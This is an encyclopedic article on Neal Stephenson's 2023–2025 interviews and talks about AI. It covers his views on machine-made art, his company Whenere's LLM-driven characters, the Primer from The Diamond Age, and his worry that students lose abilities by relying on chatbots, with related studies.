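# Neal Stephenson's interviews and talks on AI and large language models, 2023–2025

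## Who Stephenson is and where he spoke about AI

Neal Stephenson is an American novelist who writes science fiction and historical fiction, much of it about computers, money and the history of science. He became known among technologists for *Snow Crash* (1992), which introduced the word "metaverse", and *The Diamond Age* (1995), about a girl who learns from a book that adapts to her. Within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and conference organisers were asking Stephenson about it. He responded in at least a dozen interviews, talks and panels between early 2023 and December 2025. He first discussed art, and kept returning to it. By 2025 he was talking more about students who let a chatbot do their work, and about how people might live alongside non-human intelligences.

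### Novels and companies

The magazine Skeptic reports that Stephenson comes from a family of engineers and scientists and took a degree in geography and physics at Boston University. Besides writing fiction, he was on the technical staff of Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, from 1999 to 2006, and was chief futurist of Magic Leap, which makes augmented-reality headsets, from 2014 to 2020, according to *Neal Stephenson*, a short biography from the 3D-mapping company Cesium. Neither job was in research on language models. He has also been writing code for more than fifty years, according to HumanX's conference biography, *Neal Stephenson*.

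*Snow Crash* was his third novel and his breakthrough. *Neal Stephenson talks metaverse and AI’s gaming future* (Campbell, 2023) describes its setting as a United States that no longer has a government, where corporations control the territory and hackers and petty criminals run their schemes in a shared 3D world, the Metaverse. The book is known as a dystopia, but Stephenson told Matthew Ball (2024), in *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*, that it was also a parody of one, and that its Metaverse is just a communications medium that different people use in different ways. When Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, he was working in a machine shop. A former colleague texted him "I'm sorry for your loss," and he had to search the web to understand the message. Other big firms followed Facebook within two days, and then many small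 ones, which he said were calling themselves AI companies a year and a half later. Interviewers' questions to him also shifted from the metaverse to AI.

Interviewers who ask Stephenson about AI usually ask about *The Diamond Age*, his novel about the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that teaches a child and adapts to her as she grows. Stephenson (2025) retold the Primer's origin in *Emerson, AI, and The Force*. Lord Finkle-McGraw, a self-made magnate in a neo-Victorian society, has used his money to make his children's lives easier, and finds that they lack the traits that made him successful. He suspects this is because they never had to work hard or overcome anything, and he expects his granddaughter to turn out the same. He cannot openly interfere with how her parents raise her, but they can hardly object to an educational book, so he commissions one from John Hackworth,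 an engineer at one of his companies. Three girls end up with copies. Two lose interest, but the third, who comes from a poor and abusive home, gains almost superhuman abilities. A human actor, or "ractor", voices the text remotely, which keeps the Primer a luxury until a man who wants to mass-produce it resorts to synthetic voices. In *Neal Stephenson's AI Predictions*, an interview for The Atlantic, Stephenson told Matteo Wong (2024) that the idea came from a crib mobile with cards that parents were supposed to swap for others as their baby's eyesight developed. He gave little thought to the AI that such a book would need and "just kind of assumed it would be there".

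In 2024 Stephenson was promoting *Polostan*, published on 15 October. It is the first book in *Bomb Light*, a series of historical novels about the physics of the 1930s and 1940s and the development of the atomic bomb. In Conversations with Tyler's *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels (Ep. 226)* (2024), he explained that the story starts around 1932, when physicists discovered the neutron, and that later volumes will follow other characters before the storylines meet in the 1940s. The series probably explains why the bomb comes up so often in his conversations about AI. The podcast's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked him whether AI secrets would leak as atomic secrets had, and Stephenson opened his remarks in New Zealand the next year by comparing chatbots with hydrogen bomb tests.

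He also has a commercial interest in the technology, which anyone who quotes him as a plain opponent of AI leaves out. He co-founded Lamina1, a blockchain company that aims to help creators get paid in an open metaverse, and Whenere, whose AI characters let fans enter a story's world through conversation. Inworld AI's *Meet Inworld's new prolific advisory team* (2023) announced in October that he had become an adviser to the company, whose software Whenere builds on. The connection began earlier. Stephenson recalls in his newsletter that a group of senior people from the games industry saw films of his first Inworld character in 2023, and he told Wong in February 2024 that he had worked with a start-up of this kind "about a year ago". That puts the work at roughly the time of his first dismissive interviews about AI. Ball's interview with him, published in 2024, carried a notice that Whenere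 was crowdfunding.

### Language models and hallucinations

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. During training, the model receives the start of a passage and predicts the next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write. To answer a question, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it on, and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose answers a computer can check.

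The first stage of training favours the probable continuation, which is often but not always true. When it is false, the result can be a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Stephenson's example for Wong was the lawyers who used ChatGPT to draft legal documents and got back plausible precedents that did not exist. In the same interview, he called a chatbot "a statistics engine that creates sentences that sound accurate." That describes the first stage of training fairly well, but it is less accurate about what the later stages add. Stephenson does not object to hallucinations everywhere. They fascinated him in the game characters he had worked on, because he could watch new patterns emerge from the material that went in, but he said they become a fault in a law office or a classroom.

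Stephenson often uses "AI" more loosely than this, to mean any generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Working out which kind he means takes some care. When Wong reminded him that he had called such output "hollow and uninteresting" a year before, he said he had probably been thinking of image generators.

### The interviews and talks

That phrase comes from the earlier of two interviews that appeared within days of each other, three months after ChatGPT's release. The Irish Times' *There won’t be a metaverse used by millions until it has experiences* (2023) reprints a Financial Times interview. The reprint came out on 2 March, so the original appeared no later than that. Only the last two answers deal with AI. On 3 March, Stephenson appeared on CoinDesk TV's "First Mover" with an executive from Sotheby's, which was auctioning the manuscript of *Snow Crash*.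 CoinDesk's *Neal Stephenson Says AI-Generated ChatGPT Is ‘Simply Not Interesting’* (2023) gives a few quotations from the segment. The headline is harsher than the quotations. Stephenson's first words on the subject were "I think it depends on how it's used", and he used "simply not interesting" to describe a decision that an algorithm makes in place of an artist.

The written record is even thinner for his talk at the Augmented World Expo, a trade conference for virtual and augmented reality, where he spoke on stage with its founder, Ori Inbar. ARPost's *AWE USA 2023 Day One* (2023) places him on the first day, which was 31 May according to Voices of VR's *AWE Panel on the Intersection of AI and the Metaverse* (2023). Campbell put AI in his headline but quoted Stephenson only on the metaverse. The written record of Stephenson's view of AI is one line in the organisers' summary of the session,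 *Metaverse Building Blocks Are Already Here* (Boland, 2023), which says AI will matter for everything from game characters to the making of 3D objects. The organisers have also posted the video. For Consensus 2024, a conference that CoinDesk runs, CoinDesk's agenda listed a session on what he had got right and wrong about modern technology, but the agenda is not evidence of what anyone said there.

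The other 2024 appearances are better documented. Wong cut his interview for length and clarity but kept the question-and-answer form. There are full, lightly edited transcripts of Ball's joint interview with Stephenson and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, and of the conversation with Cowen, recorded on 9 October. The transcripts let a reader tell Stephenson's settled opinions from answers he improvised. In his reply to Cowen about AI secrets, for example, he said he had not thought about the subject before, then guessed that a company that had spent billions of dollars on a set of weights would try to keep them secret. His remarks on art in the same conversation restate a position he had set out in his newsletter a couple of weeks earlier.

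Three more conversations are available as recordings. Skeptic's *Neal Stephenson on Predicting the Metaverse, Crypto, and AI Decades Ahead* is an October 2024 episode of The Michael Shermer Show, with a short description and a transcript marked "Coming soon". South Park Commons' *AGI, Sci-Fi, and Storytelling* is an undated panel at a start-up community in San Francisco, with the novelist Ken Liu, the investor Cyan Banister and the researcher Joscha Bach. Its chapter headings include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and a parallel between AI and nuclear technology. The latest is The Washington Post's *The sci-fi writer who predicted the future*, a podcast from 10 December 2025 hosted by the columnist Megan McArdle. Chapter headings show the topics and their order, but not Stephenson's positions.

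Stephenson published his own text of two talks he gave in 2025. *Remarks on AI from NZ* is a lightly edited version of the ten minutes with which he opened a panel at a private event in New Zealand. He wrote that the event had taken place the week before he posted, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was quoting the post by 18 May. The organisers held the event under the Chatham House Rule, which by his account left him free to repeat his own words but not to identify the other participants or repeat theirs, so any replies to him are not public. On 18 June he spoke in San Francisco at a summit of the Laude Institute, to an audience mostly of AI researchers, and afterwards posted what he called a "cleaned-up version". Both texts may be tidier than what he said aloud, but they are the fairest sources for his views because he had time to think about them and chose to publish them.

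| Date | Venue | Form | AI subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2 March 2023 | Financial Times | Interview | AI art; ChatGPT as a writing aid | Questions and answers, in The Irish Times |
| 3 March 2023 | CoinDesk TV, "First Mover" | Television interview | AI in art and writing | Video; CoinDesk's article with quotations |
| 31 May 2023 | Augmented World Expo | Interview on stage | AI for game characters and 3D objects | Video; press reports |
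| February 2024 | The Atlantic | Interview over Zoom | The Primer; hallucinations; image generators | Wong's edited questions and answers |
| 2024 | Consensus | Conference session | What his novels foresaw, AI included | Agenda entry |
| 25 June 2024 | Matthew Ball's website | Joint interview with Tim Sweeney | AI characters; the ethics of training data | Full transcript, lightly edited |
| 9 October 2024 | Conversations with Tyler | Podcast | AI novels; flaws of LLMs; the Primer; AGI | Full transcript |
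| October 2024 | The Michael Shermer Show | Podcast | The future of AI | Audio |
| May 2025 | Private event, New Zealand | Opening talk and panel | Living with non-human intelligences; students and ChatGPT | His own edited text, his side only |
| 18 June 2025 | Laude Institute summit, San Francisco | Talk | AI in education; self-reliance | His own edited text |
| Undated | South Park Commons, San Francisco | Panel | AI and nuclear technology; AGI | Recording |
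| 10 December 2025 | The Washington Post, "Reasonably Optimistic" | Podcast | Confident errors; children and schools; entry-level jobs | Audio |

Stephenson does not present himself as an authority on AI. Introducing the New Zealand text, he wrote that he had wanted to offer one or two thought-provoking notions rather than make an authoritative pronouncement, "which I'm not really qualified to do anyway", and in the talk itself he described what he would build if he knew more about how AIs work. These disclaimers should be taken seriously. He was using several AI-enhanced programs in a project of his own at the time, so he knew the tools as a user, but his claims about what the models can and cannot do need checking against tests of the models. He is a much more reliable source on novelists' daily work and what readers get out of it.

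## Whether art made by a machine can matter

In *Idea Having is not Art*, a newsletter post from autumn 2024, Stephenson argues that the work of creation happens after someone has the idea, in thousands of small choices he calls micro-decisions. Without them, he thinks, the idea might as well not exist. He writes that many published novelists, himself included, have met someone who "has an idea for a book" and proposes that the novelist write it and split the proceeds. Such people think the idea is the hard part. Somebody could have gone to Leonardo da Vinci with an idea for a picture of a woman in a chair, smiling enigmatically, but the idea would have been worthless next to the painting, where every brushstroke reflects a micro-decision. On this view, a person who types a prompt into an image generator also contributes only an idea.

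### From micro-decisions to worthlessness

In Conversations with Tyler, Stephenson argued that a work of art is "a very dense package of micro decisions", and that people like art because taking in those decisions connects them with the person who made them, whether a living writer or a sculptor who died 2,500 years ago. If the audience knows that an algorithm generated the work, that connection is gone. He also argued that anyone who can generate one such book can generate a million more with a short script, and that with an infinite supply the value of each drops to zero. So even if a generated book "reads pretty well as a novel", he doesn't expect people to be interested in it.

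Stephenson had made most of these arguments by March 2023. He told CoinDesk that a reader has "a kind of communion with the artist". On whether a bot could have written *Snow Crash*, he said "well, maybe one did", in which case its readers were looking at an algorithm's output, "and if that's interesting to you, then fine". He said he would rather support the writers he knew who were putting a lot of effort into original work. In the Financial Times interview that The Irish Times reprinted, he said that AI output may seem comparable to a person's, but is "hollow and uninteresting" without the awareness of communing with a creator. He also made an early form of the supply argument, though it was then about quality. He said that websites were already plastered with images and that "Scarcity drives quality", so AI art lacks quality because it isn't scarce. His claim to Cowen was stronger, since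 he allowed that the book might be good and still expected its value to vanish.

In February 2024 Stephenson told Wong that he probably had image generators in mind when he used the phrase "hollow and uninteresting". That is only half right. He had talked about images in the Financial Times interview, but he used the phrase at the end of his next answer, when asked whether he would use ChatGPT as a co-pilot on his next novel. By October 2024 he was applying the argument to novels again. The Atlantic interview adds a moral complaint, that image generators benefit from the uncredited work of thousands of artists. He said, admitting that he was exaggerating slightly, that one of the first uses of any new technology seems to be making things worse for artists. He also disliked the way early enthusiasts generated huge numbers of pictures and posted them all online. A painter who has to dab paint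 on a canvas may produce something bad, he said, but exercises judgment "with every paint stroke".

The step from unlimited supply to zero value is probably the weakest part of the argument. Unlimited supply pushes down the price of one more item of the same kind, but a reader can still get something out of the book she is reading, just as tap water is nearly free and still worth drinking. There have also long been more human novels than anyone can read. Stephenson told Cowen that he had too many unread ones on his shelf, and he doesn't conclude that they are worthless. On his account, they keep their value because a particular person wrote each of them. So the point about supply adds little unless the point about communion already holds.

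### Other people's hands

Cowen objected that readers may not know that an AI wrote all or part of a book. Stephenson called this "an interesting thought experiment" and said that someone would have to craft a lie, and perhaps create a fake fan club for the supposed author. He guessed that this was possible, but said he personally wasn't interested. A better reply would have been that he had said "if we know", so a successful deception doesn't contradict him, any more than a forged letter from a friend shows that people don't care who writes to them. Still, his prediction can only hold where readers are able to find out, and publishers may have a motive to keep quiet. He also didn't address the case where an AI writes only part of the book. A novelist who lets a model draft some of the chapters needs no fake fan club, and readers can still commune with a real person in the rest of the book.

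Tim Boucher, who defends AI-assisted art as someone who makes it, objects to the remark about paint strokes. He accepts that it makes sense for a single output viewed in isolation, but he thinks a single output is more like one dab of paint. He sees the work as the whole process of writing a prompt, judging and modifying what comes back, trying again many times, and selecting and arranging a final set. He compares even someone who types "dog on a bike" and stops there to a person who takes a snapshot of an actual dog on a bike. The photographer, he argues, has also left nearly everything to a machine, and copyright law still treats the snapshot as that person's work.

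If micro-decisions are what matters, it is hard to see how Stephenson could exclude Boucher. He could say that picking the best of forty finished faces is a coarser decision than painting one, because the user never decides how the light falls on the cheek. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues similarly in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* that a ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, while a hundred-word prompt contains about a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest by averaging other writers' choices or mimicking one writer's. But he grants that someone who steered an image generator through tens of thousands of words of instructions could deserve to be called an artist, and he mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at the twenty he exhibited. Stephenson should probably grant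 the same, which would limit his argument to careless use of the tools.

Commenters on Stephenson's post raised a different difficulty. One, trained in fine art, wrote that the gallery world makes no distinction between works that artists make themselves and works they commission and put their names on, especially since Andy Warhol and his Factory. Another makes furniture from parts that computer-controlled machines cut for him, and hesitates to call himself an artist. Yet he wrote that the sculptor Donald Judd seems to him to be an artist, even though Judd had factories make parts and employees assemble them.

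Warhol is an easier case for Stephenson than Judd. People made the prints in Warhol's Factory, so someone who admires one is still in contact with human decisions, even if some of the credit has gone to the wrong person. Judd is harder because a plain metal box doesn't look dense with decisions, yet people travel to Marfa, Texas, to see his installations. Density therefore can't fully explain why art matters. But Judd did fix the material, proportions and spacing, leaving very little for the factory to decide, whereas someone who types a short prompt leaves nearly everything to the program. Perhaps the test should be how much of what the viewer sees was chosen by a person. This is compatible with the spirit of Stephenson's view, but it makes the difference between human and machine art a matter of degree.

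### Enjoying it and valuing it

Stephenson's 2023 remarks about quality lean towards the claim that people cannot enjoy machine-made work. His comments to Cowen depend only on a different claim, that people won't value such work once they know a machine made it.

Blind tests count against the idea as a general claim about enjoyment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three AI models from 2024 to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Two groups compared human and AI excerpts in blind pairs: 28 readers with the same training as the writers, and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing,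 with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (1 means no preference, and lower values favour the humans). The general readers already leaned towards the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 individual authors, and the trained readers switched to preferring the AI excerpts. Their odds ratio for quality rose to 1.87 and the general readers' to 5.42, which by the researchers' model means choosing the AI excerpt 58% and 70% of the time. For fidelity to the author's style, the figures were 74% and 80%. Because the passages were only 450 words long and the general readers hardly agreed with each other about quality, the study can't settle what people would make of a whole book. It does show that readers can prefer machine-made prose when they don't know its origin. It also gives some support to Stephenson's premise about supply.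 The extra training plus 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length, though this leaves out the work of turning raw text into a publishable novel.

Telling readers that AI wrote a piece lowers their opinion of it slightly. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found a consistent "AI disclosure penalty" for creative writing across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, according to their abstract, which Lewis (2026) reprints in *Selling Advice*. The penalty averaged 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross. Stephenson is therefore right about the direction, but the drop is far too small to reduce the value to zero.

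A smaller experiment gives more evidence about the reason for the penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers were told the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", some were told it was Claude, and some were shown no author. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the J. Taylor label, 4.52 with the Claude label and 4.37 with no author, but these differences are not reliable. The gap of about 4% between the human and AI labels is compatible with the larger study's penalty, but the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The labels had a huge effect on readers' guesses at how long the story had taken to write, which were typically 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. The longer readers thought the author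 had spent, the more they tended to enjoy the story, even when they knew it was Claude's.

This is a correlation, and enjoying the story may have raised readers' guesses rather than the reverse. Still, it roughly fits Stephenson's claim that people respond to the decisions they sense behind a text. But J. Taylor doesn't exist. Readers credited him with about two and a half hours of work on a story that nobody wrote, so whatever contact they felt with him was imaginary. Todasco and Cesare also found that readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under Taylor's, while the gap disappeared among readers who liked AI. Stephenson may be describing himself and readers like him more accurately than people in general. But neither labelling study tested whether anybody would buy a generated novel or follow its "author" for twenty years, which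 is closer to what he predicted.

### Whenere and invented dialogue

Stephenson's own company, Whenere, looks at first like a counterexample to his argument, because an LLM generates its characters' dialogue. As he explained to Ball, a Whenere researcher first builds a character's "brain" with Inworld's software, specifying what the character knows, what it doesn't know and its personality. When a user talks to the character, a speech-to-text program passes the words to the brain, where an LLM generates a reply that suits the character's knowledge and personality. ElevenLabs' software turns the reply into a sound file, and the system adds visemes, the basic units of facial animation, so that the face will match the speech. Epic's game engine, Unreal Engine, then shows a nearly photorealistic figure speaking the line with a fitting expression.

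The new kind of character appealed to Stephenson partly because games had been stuck. Most revolve around shooting, he said, because a mouse is so well suited to putting a crosshair on a target and clicking. The first such character he worked on was Virj, from the extended *Snow Crash* universe. He and his colleagues began with modest expectations and were "astounded by how well this thing worked".

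It also explains why he calls hallucination a feature in games but a fault in teaching. A user can ask a character anything, and no writer can prepare every answer. If somebody asks a minor character what she had for breakfast, the model has to make something up, and because she is fictional, there is no true answer to get wrong. But a Sherlock Holmes who had never heard of Watson would annoy the fans Whenere wants, so the researcher's instructions about what a character knows are very important.

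Stephenson's work with Virj conflicts with the blunt version of what he says about art. Nobody made the micro-decisions in the sentence that the user hears, and the program can produce an unlimited number of such sentences. A person who writes down a character's traits and leaves the lines to a program looks a lot like the idea haver. His wording is also inconsistent. In March 2023 he called an algorithm's decision "simply not interesting", but he told Ball that he and his colleagues had been amazed at "how interesting the results could be" with Virj.

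Part of his defence was already in the Financial Times interview, where he said the game he had played most in the past year was Valheim, which generates an enormous random world for every new game. He praised its art direction, music and sense of humour. So he was happy to wander through an algorithm's output as long as people had designed the setting with care. Whenere fits that description fairly well. Its staff choose the world, the character and the voice, all drawing on the original novelist's decisions. The user supplies half the conversation and can also invent new storylines or move the furniture, which is closer to play than to reading a novel.

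The defence seems sound, but Stephenson can't keep both it and the blunt version, because if the human decisions around a generated part can make the whole worthwhile, Boucher can say the same about his pictures. In his October 2025 newsletter post *What I've been up to* (Graphomane), Stephenson described Whenere as doing something "actually fun and humane with AI". The company was then preparing its first round of user testing, so he could not yet know whether fans would feel any connection with what they found there.

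### Training data and payment

Ball also asked Stephenson and Sweeney about the ethics of training data. Sweeney said that, outside university research, companies shouldn't train AI on anything unless they own it or have clear and explicit permission from its creator. Stephenson neither accepted nor rejected this, but said that a lot of the trouble came from the intent, or perceived intent, of the people building these systems, who kept telling famous actresses and artists that AI would replace them. He called this "a really odd series of PR gaffes". His answer was mild, given that he had complained to Wong a few months earlier about the uncredited work of thousands of artists.

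Stephenson went on to say that Whenere was starting with older books in the public domain to avoid disputes over ownership, and that its researcher kept footnotes on the sources for each character's knowledge and manner of speaking. These steps cover the material that Whenere adds, but not the data used to train the LLM that composes the sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that most companies building AI use massive datasets of books, typically without permission. Unless Whenere's model is an exception, Stephenson's objection to image generators and Sweeney's rule both apply to his own product.

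In 2022, Stephenson's blockchain company, Lamina1, had floated the more ambitious idea of tracing how much each input influenced an AI's output and paying its maker accordingly. This resembles his general case for blockchains in the Financial Times interview, where he imagined an avatar moving between virtual places with an outfit and a magic sword made by designers who don't know each other. A ledger can record who made a virtual sword because the sword remains a separate object, but training mixes the influence of every text into the same weights. To measure exactly what one book contributed, a developer would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results. That is not feasible for millions of books, so any real scheme would have to pay on estimates. The models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on a single author's complete works are an easier case, since it is at least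 obvious whose books made the difference.

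## Whether The Diamond Age predicted AI tutors, and what students lose

Wong wrote in the introduction to his Atlantic interview with Stephenson that perhaps no writer had been more clairvoyant about current technology. One of his main examples was the Primer, in essence "a personalized and ultra-advanced chatbot", which Stephenson imagined nearly three decades before ChatGPT. The historian Niall Ferguson goes further in *AI's great brain robbery*, writing that such a primer now exists in several competing forms, for anyone with an internet connection. Gulf Today's *AI is advancing even faster than Stephenson imagined* (2025) makes a similar case but grants that the novel's nanotechnology is still out of reach.

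### How much he foresaw

Stephenson takes much less credit. He told Wong that the technology behind the Primer wasn't really AI as people now think of it. The people he had been talking to were working on secure, anonymous communication over the internet. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen passed on a reader's question about how Stephenson had become better at predicting the future than almost anyone else. Stephenson attributed this to a "scattershot phenomenon". A science-fiction novel may contain many inventions, some of them rather vague. People generously forget the ones that never arrive, and when something resembling another appears, somebody says the novelist invented it.

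*The Diamond Age* supports his point. The molecular nanotechnology that powers the Primer hasn't arrived, and one detail that looks like foresight probably wasn't. Characters in the novel say "pseudo-intelligence" instead of AI, a term Wong suggested critics of chatbots might appreciate. Stephenson had forgotten about it. He thought it was probably part of the book's running gag, in which people with Victorian prejudices discuss high technology and would take offence at the idea of computers replacing brains. The novel also reverses the costs, making the human voice the expensive part and taking the intelligence behind the story for granted. The title of one chapter of the South Park Commons panel, "Wrong specifics, right methodology", roughly describes the novel too.

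Stephenson foresaw the appeal of an AI tutor and much of what it would have to do. He was less accurate about whether the tutor or the student would be in charge. The Primer sets problems that Nell, the girl who gets the most out of it, has to solve, whereas a student with a chatbot can give her problems to the machine.

At the Laude Institute in June 2025, Stephenson assessed *The Diamond Age*. He was happy that the Primer doesn't always produce great results, because two of the three girls lose interest, which seemed to him "a measured and realistic outcome". He was less happy with the techno-utopian thinking that had influenced him. In the mid-1990s he and many others assumed that making the world's knowledge available to everyone would unlock vast stores of human potential. To some degree it did, he said, but many people would rather watch TikTok for eight hours a day, and many who "do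 research" online come away believing in chemtrails. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises earlier research that supports his doubts. Merely expanding access to computers and the internet has not consistently raised achievement, but programs that adapt to a student's level, as the Primer does, or give targeted practice and immediate feedback have done better, particularly in mathematics.

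### What a chatbot lacks as a tutor

Stephenson doesn't think an LLM on its own is such a book. His first complaint, made to Wong, was that LLMs hallucinate because they have no underlying brain to tell whether their sentences are correct. This matters more in teaching than in most uses, because a child who asks a question is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

He also said that there must be thousands of explanations of the Pythagorean theorem online, and that the real need is for a tutor to understand each child's learning style and connect her at once to the explanation that fits. He thought this sounded like a job for AI, but a different kind of AI from LLMs. This complaint is less convincing, because psychologists have mostly failed to find that matching lessons to a "learning style" helps. There is better evidence for matching lessons to what a student already knows, as the crib mobile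 that gave Stephenson the idea for the Primer was meant to do, and a chatbot can at least attempt that by asking her.

By October 2024 Stephenson accepted that LLMs supplied part of what the Primer needs. Cowen described a model that will teach almost any legitimate subject, set multiple-choice questions and grade the answers. Stephenson asked how anyone would create the "special relationship between the learner and the object". He said that asking a chatbot to teach you something isn't as compelling, and that he didn't know of many people who used it that way. Somebody would have to package it as an object that a child could pick up and open to the page she needed that day. His remark about how people use chatbots now looks mistaken. Contractor and Reyes cite figures showing that college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages and that more than a quarter of those messages relate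 to learning, though these figures don't show whether the students feel any bond with the program.

Around 2012, a Reddit user who wanted to make the Primer real asked Stephenson what to be sure to get right. Stephenson answered, "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them." Willison (2024) recirculated the answer in *A tip from Neal Stephenson*. It fits the novel, in which a devoted human actor reads to Nell.

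In *Exorcising us of the Primer*, Andy Matuschak (2024) doubts that the human voice makes much difference. He works on tools for learning, and reports that most technologists in his field say they dream of "building the Primer". He once said the same, and would still keep much of the Primer. Nell learns by doing, gets quick feedback, and needs less help as she improves, so the help fades. But the Primer has an agenda for her that nobody tells her about, and the actor reads from a script and can't see her responses. Matuschak finds this immoral and self-defeating. Finkle-McGraw wanted to produce independent thinkers, yet Nell spends her entire intellectual life on problems the Primer chose for her.

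Matuschak also thinks that learning disguised as a game can hold Nell's attention only because she has so little else in her life, whereas most children could play Fortnite instead. That may explain better than anything in Stephenson's talk why the two better-off girls put the book down. Matuschak doesn't blame Stephenson for any of this, since Stephenson was writing a novel and technologists mistook his plot device for a goal because they had come up with nothing better.

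### Amputation and the handwritten exam

By 2025 Stephenson worried more about the abilities people lose by using chatbots than about what chatbots fail to teach. In New Zealand that May, he quoted the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's remark that every augmentation is also an amputation, meaning that a person who hands a task to a tool loses the ability to do it. He had first heard the line twenty years earlier from a Stanford computer scientist, whose audience of colleagues could understand the warning, whereas now billions of people had suddenly got access to AI. He called this "the main thing I worry about currently as far as AI is concerned". The teachers whose conversations he followed all reported that their students "use ChatGPT for everything, and in consequence learn nothing". He feared that at least one generation would become like the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*,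 mental weaklings who depend on technologies they don't understand and couldn't rebuild. Willison quoted this passage on his blog without the long comparison between AIs and animals that takes up most of the talk.

Stephenson's remedy was to make students take exams in supervised classrooms, writing their answers by hand on blank paper. He said schools could start tomorrow because all exams used to work this way, and the only obstacles were institutional inertia and parents who don't want their children seriously challenged. A month later, at the Laude Institute, he was less optimistic and more realistic. He said many students never really learned to write by hand, and the extra work would fall on teachers who are already stressed and underpaid.

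Stephenson's evidence about the scale of the problem was thin. He relied on what teachers told each other, and recommended the teachers' forum on Reddit, where those with the worst classes probably have the most reason to post. In June he said that conventional education had "essentially stopped functioning". Surveys don't show anything so drastic. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), large surveys have found little or no change in how many high-school students report cheating with AI. Surveys designed to reduce the effect of embarrassment on students' answers put the share of college students who have cheated with AI at between 20% and 34%. But students have good reasons to under-report, and records of their actual behavior look worse.

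### From Emerson to failure

Because of this worry, Stephenson argued in the Laude talk that any use of AI in schools should leave students needing AI less. The New York Times had just described an OpenAI plan to build an AI "study buddy" into university education. He argued that such a system would be a vocational course in how to be of service to AIs if it only made students rely more on them.

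To find out how anyone might teach that, Stephenson reread *Self-Reliance*, the Ralph Waldo Emerson essay from which he had copied passages into a notebook after college, but it didn't help. Emerson repeatedly tells his readers to trust the insights that come to their own minds. This was good advice for Emerson, who had been to Boston Latin and Harvard and had spent time with Wordsworth and Coleridge, and probably for readers with a similar education. For people who know less and think less systematically, Stephenson said, "it's rubbish". He compared following the advice to Luke Skywalker switching off his targeting computer in *Star Wars*, and offered himself as a cautionary example. While he was poring over Emerson, he was writing what is by far his worst novel, which he never published.

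Stephenson found a better answer in his own novel. Besides knowledge and skill, the young Finkle-McGraw acquired "a stance", the conviction that he had a fighting chance against whatever obstacles he met, and he failed to pass it on to his children. People acquire this stance by trying difficult things and sometimes failing, preferably with good mentors and with friends facing the same difficulties. AI tools remove the failure by giving users a solution before they get stuck, and users don't know how the machine produced it. Stephenson traces this to an industry that raises money by showing that its products solve problems. But he sees no reason in principle why somebody couldn't build an AI to make students more self-reliant.

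The Emerson story doesn't quite fit this conclusion. If self-confidence without much knowledge leads to a terrible novel, then students need more than self-confidence. They also need the kind of knowledge that made Emerson's hunches worth following, and a patient machine that explains things might help them gain it. One commenter on Stephenson's post, who works with young people in science and technology, wrote that the self-taught can now reach the frontier of a field much more easily. Another asked why Stephenson assumed that schools had taught self-reliance before LLMs.

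*The Diamond Age* hints at what a tutor that allowed failure would be like. In a scene that Matuschak analyses, Nell has to light a fire with wet logs and fails until she is in tears. The Primer then makes a spark land on dry grass, and later has a gust of wind blow some leaves towards her. Matuschak writes that the Primer lets her struggle but never lets her fail. Stephenson probably means something like this when he praises failure, since he wants mentors on hand, and a student who only ever fails will presumably learn to give up.

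Stephenson pointed to a practical arrangement proposed in Ferguson's essay. Students would spend a substantial part of each day in "the Cloister", an electronics-free place for reading books and talking with teachers and fellow students. At other times they would go to "the Starship" and use everything that AI and the internet have to offer. Stephenson thought the plan would work if anyone could implement it. Jason Fletcher, in *Letter to the Editor in The Times*, asked where universities would find students able to cope with the cloister when schools were getting them used to screens. Fletcher has an interest in the answer, since he is headmaster of a school in Cambridge that teaches with books and handwriting, but Stephenson's own remark about students who can't write by hand supports his concern.

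### The MIT study

The only research Stephenson cited at the Laude Institute had appeared eight days earlier. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, had 20 minutes for each essay, and wore caps of electrodes that detect tiny changes in voltage (electroencephalography, or EEG).

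Connectivity between brain regions was strongest and most widespread in the group without tools, weaker in the search group, and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. After three essays, 18 participants swapped conditions for a fourth. Those who gave up ChatGPT showed more connectivity than before, but less than those who had worked without tools from the start. Connectivity also increased in those who started using ChatGPT, whereas one would expect it to fall if the tool simply reduced brain activity.

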